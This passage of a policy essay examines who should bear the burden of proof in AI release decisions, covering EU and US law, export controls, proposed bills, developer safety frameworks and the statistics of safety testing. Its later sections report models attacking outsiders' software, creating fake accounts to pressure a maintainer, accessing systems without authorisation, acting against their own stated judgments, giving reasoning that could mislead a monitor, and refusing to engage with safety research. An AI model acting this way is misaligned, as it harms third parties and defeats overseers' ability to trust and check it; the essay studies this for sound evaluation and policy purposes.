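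The inference from silence is also unreliable here. A defendant who presents no psychologist may have nothing good to show, but he may also be unable to afford one or afraid of confessing. Together, these considerations favour leaving the burden of persuasion on the prosecutor in most cases. They could still support asking the young person to produce some evidence on matters only he or his family can know about, if the court pays for experts and protects his statements.

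### The case for making AI developers show safety

The familiar rule that the party seeking a change should justify it doesn't help much with AI. A developer wants to change who can use its system, but where companies are free to release, the regulator is asking for the change. The other considerations are more useful, and several support putting the burden on the developer. It has the model, the training records and the test results, and it is often richer than the agency that would have to challenge it.

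In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) applied this reasoning even before release, proposing to prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer supplied affirmative evidence of safety. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) set out a fuller scheme, in which a regulator would choose the categories of risk and the highest acceptable probability for each. The developer would have to show that its activities stayed below those limits, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

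They suggest strict limits, such as 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for losing control of an AI system, 1 in 10,000 for serious harm from misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They stress that the numbers are only illustrations. The developer's case could include evidence of how the model behaves in tests, what happens inside it and how the company trained it. The regulator could also look at security, emergency plans and the company's safety culture.

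Wasil and colleagues borrow the principle from other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulation, for instance, requires reactor designers to show that serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years. They also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Earlier flights had returned safely despite erosion that the designers had not expected, and Feynman argued that this did not guarantee the next flight would be safe. Similarly, an AI model that has behaved well so far might not continue to do so if its developer does not understand why it behaved well.

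The threshold formula helps test whether such limits are reasonable. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance that a release leads to a catastrophe makes sense when the catastrophe is about 100,000 times as bad as losing the benefit of the release. If wrongly restricting a model costs society $100 million, the catastrophe would have to cost about $10 trillion. That may be a fair figure for a deadly engineered pandemic, but it would be far too high for most chatbot failures. The paper also doesn't specify whether its limits apply per model, per year or over a system's whole life, which could greatly change how strict they are.

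The argument is strongest for open weights. A regulator that wrongly blocks their release can change its mind next month, so the loss is mostly the delay, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Delay can be harmful, especially if the model would have sped up medical research. Still, the release decision differs from juvenile transfer, where a mistake in either direction can be hard to undo and the proceedings use up the time available for treatment.

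For a hosted model, *H* is usually smaller because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. *B* depends on the restriction. Wrongly requiring extra safeguards may affect most users very little, as the small gap between the benchmark scores of Fable and Mythos suggests. Wrongly keeping the same model inside the company would deprive everyone else of it. A low threshold, with the burden on the developer, could therefore be right for decisions about removing safeguards, while a higher threshold might be right for decisions about allowing any public access.

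### Does a duty to show safety amount to a ban?

One objection to requiring proof of safety is that nobody yet knows how to prove a frontier AI system safe, so the requirement would in effect prohibit every release. Requiring proof works well when engineers know what a safe product looks like and the regulator wants to make sure that the company built one, but engineers may not have that knowledge for frontier models.

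Supporters of the duty concede some of this. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for frontier systems were few. Raman, Madkour and colleagues also favour affirmative safety in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but they acknowledge that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. A developer could hardly use such an estimate to show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000.

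The law can require evidence without requiring certainty. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Addington*, where the strictest standard might have made commitment impossible. It allowed a lower standard but left the burden on the state. The formula leads to the same conclusion, because the threshold falls to zero only if restriction has no downside or the harm is infinite. Raman and colleagues likewise call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. A regulator could require specified tests, effective safeguards and a plan for withdrawing the model, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable at the tier in question.

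This reply works only if the regulator says how much evidence is enough. Current testing is limited, so if any set of test results will do, the duty is a formality. If the developer must prove that the probability of catastrophe is tiny, the rule again amounts to a ban. A workable rule has to set a standard between these two, and the wording of the burden does not determine what that standard is.

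Supporters of the formula should admit that it may still result in a temporary ban at some tiers. If the best available evidence leaves a 20% chance that publishing a model's weights would be dangerous, and the threshold is 10%, then under the formula the weights should stay private. But the same model might have only a 2% chance of being dangerous when the developer hosts it with safeguards. The developer would then meet a 10% threshold for hosting the model without being certain that it is safe.

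A critic can accept this argument and still reject a strict rule by disputing *H* and *B*. Restricting one company prevents less harm if less careful developers in other countries will release similar systems anyway, and the threshold should then rise. But the restriction prevents more harm if it makes an agreement with those countries more likely. Changing who carries the burden of proof cannot resolve these disagreements about politics and technology.

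## Who carries the burden in AI release decisions now?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a law requiring a developer to convince a regulator that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Developers mostly have to assess their models, publish some of what they find and report serious incidents. A government that wants to stop a release generally has to justify it. In June 2026, however, the US government cut off access to two models with 90 minutes' notice. Developers' own rules often set a heavier burden than the law does.

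### The European Union's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the closest thing in force to presumptive waiver. It imposes some duties on every general-purpose model and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, Article 51 uses computing power as a stand-in and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

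Article 52 lets the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, argue for an exception:

1. The provider notifies the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the arguments are not good enough and the provider has not shown that the model lacks systemic risk, the Commission must reject them. The model then stays in the heavier class.

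The provider therefore has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that performs no better than one trained with a tenth of the computing power, and submits test results to show this. If the Commission's staff suspect that the tests understate what the model can do, and cannot determine whether they do, the company loses. The Act sets no standard of proof comparable to "clear and convincing", although the word "exceptionally" suggests that few providers should expect to succeed.

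Like a 16th birthday in Minnesota, computing power is a trigger that is fairly easy to establish but gives little information about the individual case. A court can check a birth certificate, but the Commission depends largely on the developer's own count. Better training methods can also produce a dangerous model with less computing power, so the Commission may change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. To designate one, the Commission must apply criteria such as the model's size, test results and number of users, and the provider faces no initial presumption against it.

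Under Article 52(5), a provider whose model the Commission designated by its own decision can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the request fails, the provider can ask again six months later. That is more generous than the "once an adult, always an adult" laws. But the article gives no matching right to a provider that crossed the computing threshold and failed to win an exception.

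The provider has less to lose than a teenager at a transfer hearing. If its model has systemic risk, the provider must test it more, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not require approval for release, so a provider that loses the argument over systemic risk can still put its model on the market if it meets these duties. The nearest equivalent in juvenile law would be a hearing after which a teenager who lost stayed in juvenile court under stricter supervision.

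If the Commission wants to go further, it carries the burden. It can require a provider to reduce a risk after the Commission's own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Where necessary and appropriate, it can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So when the evidence is unclear, the provider has the extra duties but keeps its model on the market.

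### An exemption that developers grant themselves

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or assessing credit. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list of high-risk uses is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions. These include performing only a narrow procedural task and preparing material for a human assessment. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt.

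The provider decides whether its system qualifies for lighter treatment, without needing an official's prior approval. It must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market and give them to national authorities on request. An authority that doubts the assessment can investigate and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

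So the provider has to produce an argument, but it does not have to persuade anyone unless an authority takes up the case. Prior approval for each of the thousands of ordinary office tools on the market would be slow and mostly pointless. The arrangement would be much harder to defend for a frontier model, because one wrong assessment could affect millions of users before an authority looked at it.

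A provider gains little by claiming this exemption from the duties for high-risk systems until those duties apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### State laws in the United States

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus among regulators that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the leading American example. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

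Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they deploy a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation but must prove the violation in court.

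SB 53 does not require a developer to delay release when its risk assessment is inconclusive. A company could publish an honest summary that leaves a serious danger unresolved and release the model the same day. The exception is that large developers must follow their own published frameworks, so a company that has promised to hold back any model it cannot show to be safe must keep that promise. But it can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

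New York came closer to regulating the release itself. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as biological weapons. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended version drops the prohibition and follows California's approach.

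The deleted sentence would have required developers to judge the risk before release, but in a dispute the attorney general would have had the burden of proving that the risk was unreasonable. If experts were evenly divided, the developer would probably have won. Still, the sentence would have given the state grounds to sue over a dangerous release even if the developer had published everything the law required. Under the amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, the state needs other grounds, such as a missing framework, a false statement or a failure to report an incident within 72 hours.

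Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The audits should make it harder for a company to publish a good framework and ignore it, but an annual audit may come months after a model is released.

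### Presumptions in export licensing

American export control officials already use presumptions to decide who may receive a technology. When a company applies for a licence to send a controlled item abroad, the Commerce Department follows a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses the licence unless the applicant gives a good reason for an exception, and under a "presumption of approval", it grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. For other items, it decides case by case with no presumption.

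These presumptions protect less than courtroom presumptions do. No judge hears both sides, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. An applicant who thinks officials ignored a presumption of approval has little chance of proving it to an independent reviewer.

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied this system to AI models in its AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Applications to send them to China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have faced a presumption of denial. Applications to export advanced chips to many other countries would have had a presumption of approval up to a national quota. The rule did not cover published weights, so it would have let a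 developer release a model irreversibly to the whole world without a licence.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described it as subject to a policy of non-enforcement, which is weaker than repeal. No general rule on model weights replaced it, and the next export control on AI models came in a letter to a single company.

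### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used an export control to suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, needed a licence to use them. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

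The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may do without one. To send it, the department had to conclude that there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching foreign military or intelligence services, but it did not have to prove this to anyone beforehand. Anthropic had been able to offer its models unless the government objected, but after the letter the government had to be satisfied before foreigners could use them.

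Like direct file, the letter left the other side to try to undo the decision afterwards. Anthropic could at least negotiate. On June 26 the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew the controls on both models. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the change to a new evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models.

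The department had a plausible reason to act quickly. Its letter reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had bypassed the safeguards and could access the model's full hacking abilities. Kessler, the department's export-control chief, denied in testimony reported by S&P Global that a phone call had prompted the letter, and said the government makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models. A weakness found after release is a good reason to withdraw a hosted model while its developer fixes it.

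But the government may already have had its chance to object. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release on June 9. If so, passing the government's test protected Anthropic from restriction for only three days. According to an analysis in Lawfare, other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had similar capabilities, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. On that evidence, restricting Fable 5 alone would have prevented little harm.

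The legal basis is doubtful too. The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that the letter covered the models themselves without identifying the controlled items that users might obtain from them. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Now that the controls have been withdrawn, these questions may remain unanswered until the department sends another letter.

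### A voluntary framework that works like a licence

The White House also has a less forceful way to influence a release. Under its June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies use classified tests to make that judgment. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

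Participation is formally voluntary, so the developer doesn't have to show anything. But two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. It had planned to open its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on June 26, but instead offered a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

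The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company could treat such a request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes the administration on many issues, but the order of events supports this claim. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It mainly objects that officials can decide who gets access, and when, without published criteria or court review, so they could favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one.

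*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government finished the framework in August but shared it only with participating companies. The public therefore cannot tell what a developer must show or how certain officials must be. The case of GPT-5.6 suggests that when officials are not yet satisfied, the model stays limited to vetted users while the developer waits.

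A second voluntary arrangement relies on auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation. The companies have until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors may produce useful evidence, but if they find a problem, a "morally binding" promise gives nobody the legal power to stop a release.

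### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing these improvised controls with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ a good deal in who would have to persuade whom.

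Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act puts the heaviest burden on developers. They would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. An undecided regulator would presumably not approve, so the model would stay unreleased. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The bill would at least give the decision a basis in statute, which the White House framework lacks.

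The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. These two provisions could give different results when the evidence is unclear. A model could fail a standard because it has not been shown to meet it, but the Secretary would need some reason to think the model dangerous before blocking it.

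The draft also covers decisions made before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing its research. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI went from a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to approval for a broad launch in less than two weeks, so many releases would happen under the existing arrangements during those 18 months.

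Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations, although the government could still block a dangerous model. A developer with inconclusive test results could presumably release its model unless the government found enough reason to intervene. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that supports the approach, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules. Whether they do depends on who pays them and what happens to a verifier that misses a danger.

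The three current bills, unlike earlier drafts, would not override stronger state laws, so a developer could satisfy the federal regulator and still have to meet a heavier burden in a particular state. The FRONTIER Act grew out of one of those drafts, the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

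### Going to court to block a model

Other proposals would require the government to persuade a judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has published a blueprint under which the government would go to court to block a model. Anthropic circulated a draft bill with a similar mechanism, which leaked in October 2026. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and explain in detail why the model was dangerous, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators.

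The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public (*B* in the earlier formula). The draft did not expressly require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available (*H*), and Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected to that omission. The department would surely raise *H*, because it would have to explain the risk. Even so, a list that mentions only one kind of error may influence an unsure judge.

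Hashim thinks the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and critics expect them to compete by offering the easiest audit. Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough". The company also had an understandable reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost access to its own products on 90 minutes' notice.

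Court review would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, and it would not require the government to carry the burden of proof. Judges in Minnesota hear transfer cases in which the young person carries the burden. Congress could likewise let a developer challenge a refusal in court and still require the developer to show that its model was safe enough.

A month after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A fixed wait applies whether or not anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. It gives evaluators time to gather evidence, but someone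 still has to decide what happens if the evidence is unclear at the end.

OpenAI published its own blueprint in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical commentary on it, points out that the proposed check before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out, and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. The institute also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers and government testers could perhaps cover them faster and more independently.

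The table compares how each proposal would probably treat a model if the evidence were evenly balanced. It omits OpenAI's blueprint and Amodei's plan because both leave the details that would determine this to later rules.

| Proposal | Who has to persuade whom? | If the evidence is balanced |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developer persuades the regulator | No release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer meets federal standards; the Secretary can also block a model | Depends on how the standards are written |
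| Revised FRONTIER Act | Regulator finds grounds to block | Release |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Commerce Department persuades a court | Release |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Government persuades a court | Release |

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some opponents distrust all such plans when they come from AI companies. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large developer can afford evaluators, lawyers and a delay of several months. A smaller competitor might not be able to, and might give up before it had anything to release. Putting the burden of proof on developers adds to this disadvantage, because every applicant must then pay to gather evidence.

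The objection is strongest against a licence that every developer needs. It is weaker against laws such as SB 53, which put most of their duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. A law could exempt small companies or pay for some of their testing, but an exemption based on revenue would also exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model.

Safety advocates have also criticized Anthropic's proposals, but from the opposite direction. They objected that the leaked draft would have made a company like Anthropic harder to restrain. Both groups of critics suspect that a developer will propose rules it finds acceptable, and they are probably right to check. But a company's motives do not determine whether its proposal is good. Amodei's plan would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which a company seeking only protection from regulators would be unlikely to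 propose.

### The companies' own rules

Developers already use burdens of proof in their internal policies, and some are stricter than anything in American law. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, the company had to show that a new model was well below a danger threshold or else treat it as having crossed the threshold. Claude Opus 4's weapons tests were inconclusive, so Anthropic added filters for dangerous questions about weapons and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

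That rule placed the burden of persuasion on the people who wanted a lighter release. Failing to meet it had mild consequences, because most customers would never notice the filters. Holding back a whole model has much more serious consequences, and Anthropic has become less willing to promise that in advance. In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were not ready. It now separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

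Anthropic has nevertheless held models back without such a promise. In April 2026 it limited Mythos to selected users because the model was exceptionally good at hacking. So a company can restrict a model at its own expense when the danger seems clear. It is harder to know what it would do if its evaluators were evenly divided and a competitor was about to release a similar model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. A model rated "High" in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide.

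OpenAI has also given models the higher rating without proof that it applied. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It later rated GPT-5.6 High in both areas but below Critical in cybersecurity, according to Huxiu's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), a Chinese report on the US government's restrictions.

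The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case when a model reaches certain "critical capability levels". The company reviews the case before an outside launch and, for some capabilities, before large-scale internal use. American law largely leaves decisions about that internal use to the developer.

Each of the three companies employs the people it must persuade before it releases a model. In a transfer hearing run this way, the young person's family would choose and pay the judge. The evaluators may be conscientious, and a public framework lets outsiders notice when a company departs from it. But commercial pressure is most likely to matter in close cases, because either decision would look reasonable afterwards.

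The burden can also change with what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This has some logic, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

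## What evidence could a developer bring, and how much would it show?

A developer that must justify a release could try to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards stop people from using the ability, or that the model does not cause harm on its own initiative. Each claim needs a different kind of test, and some claims help only at certain release tiers.

Capability tests are meant to find the most a model can do. Testers may ask it about weapons biology, give it hacking challenges, or compare novices who have its help with novices who don't. They often switch off the model's safeguards first. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is harder to interpret because the testers may not have found the right way to bring the ability out. Raman and colleagues note that a capability score is an imperfect proxy for risk.

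Almost the only claim that helps a developer who wants to release open weights is that the model lacks a dangerous capability, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards or retrain the model. A developer can try to prevent a capability by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this on open models that work with proteins, and reported in October 2026 that it was effective but that the effect might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with the weights can do.

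A developer can test safeguards by paying people to try to break them and recording how often they succeed and how long it takes. An average success rate can mislead, because attackers do not choose their methods at random. A filter that stops 999 of 1,000 attempts offers little protection once somebody posts the successful one online.

Behaviour tests give a model a task and an opportunity to do harm that nobody requested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed instances of sabotage, but two of the models often refused to engage with the research. The result is less reassuring for those two, because a model can't sabotage work it declines to do.

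UK AISI learned more about harmful behaviour by accident in July 2026, when it gave several models a hacking challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. At a rate of nine in 43, a tester who ran Mythos 5 only ten times would have had about a one-in-ten chance of seeing no unsanctioned action.

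### How many clean trials are enough?

Clean trials can't prove that a model will never fail, however many a developer runs, although one failure can be enough to show that the model is dangerous. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials. The chance that it passes all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which they call the rule of three.

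About 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 are needed to support a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. How low the rate has to be depends on the release tier. At 1 in 10,000, vetted users who together give the model 1,000 tasks a day would see a failure about every ten days, while a public service handling a million tasks a day would have about 100 failures daily.

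Showing that a model's failure rate is above the limit can take far fewer trials than showing that it is below. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a failure appears in the first 100 trials, that is strong evidence that the model exceeds the limit, because a model exactly at the limit would fail that early only about 1% of the time.

Requiring a perfect record can also mean rejecting a good model. A model that fails once in 100,000 trials is ten times better than this limit requires, but it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. A rule could instead allow one failure in about 47,000 trials. But the developer and the regulator would have to agree on the number of trials beforehand. If the developer could keep adding trials until the results met the rule, an unsafe model would pass more than 5% of the time.

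### Why the trials are rarely independent or representative

The rule of three assumes that each trial adds new information and that the trials resemble real use. Tests of AI models seldom meet either condition. After the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported how eight models behaved in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead.

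| Model | Runs | Attempted attacks on outsiders | Main reason the model gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
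| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The researchers reached 300 runs for Opus 5.5 and 500 for GPT-5.5 by repeating the same 100 scenarios. If all the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1% for Opus 5.5 and below 0.6% for GPT-5.5. If a model always did the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats would add nothing, and the limit for both models would be 3%. Even the 100 scenarios are not fully independent, because one automated process wrote them all and may have consistently left out some kinds of situation.

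GPT-5.5's clean record has another weakness. The model's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles to an attack rather than the harm an attack would do. A more capable model with the same inclinations might overcome those obstacles. A developer that presented this result as proof of good behaviour would be relying on the model's lack of capability.

Real use also includes situations that no tester thought of. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. Anthropic later found the fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider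 scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate. But the incidents show why a developer cannot simply draw a random sample of future use. Nobody had planned to test what the models would do if their instructions were wrong about internet access.

### When training resembles the test

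A developer can also improve a test score without making the model much safer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined this using fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. Yet this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of situations.

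Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These looked much less like the test, because the AI itself was not under temptation. The model trained on them matched the best test score with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and it did better on the audit.

A regulator who saw only the two test scores would think the models equally safe. To tell them apart, it would need to know how the developer trained each one, or to run a test that the developer had not used to guide training. Kutasov and colleagues view their own results the same way, and say that training directly on such a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

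The experiments used Anthropic's smaller models, and the audit covers a finite set of situations. A model that does well on both tests might still fail in a third setting. But the study gives a good reason to trust a result more when the test differs from the training.

### What a model says and what it does

A developer might also ask the model directly whether it would do something harmful. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarises an experiment that compared such answers with what the model did, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe it in detail. They recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They inserted up to 16 clarifications into the model's summary of its work so far, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation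 with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it still attacked in all 25 runs that had 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. They ran the comparison on seven models, with 225 runs each, and all except Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do real harm.

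The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models. Even so, when a model says what would be wrong, that is weak evidence that it won't do it. A court has a similar problem with a psychologist's interview, since a teenager may explain well why robbery is wrong and still rob someone.

The model's written reasoning did not always reveal the danger either. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. A monitor that accepted this reasoning could miss the attack. A developer that relies on monitoring therefore needs to test whether the monitor catches harmful actions with innocent-sounding explanations.

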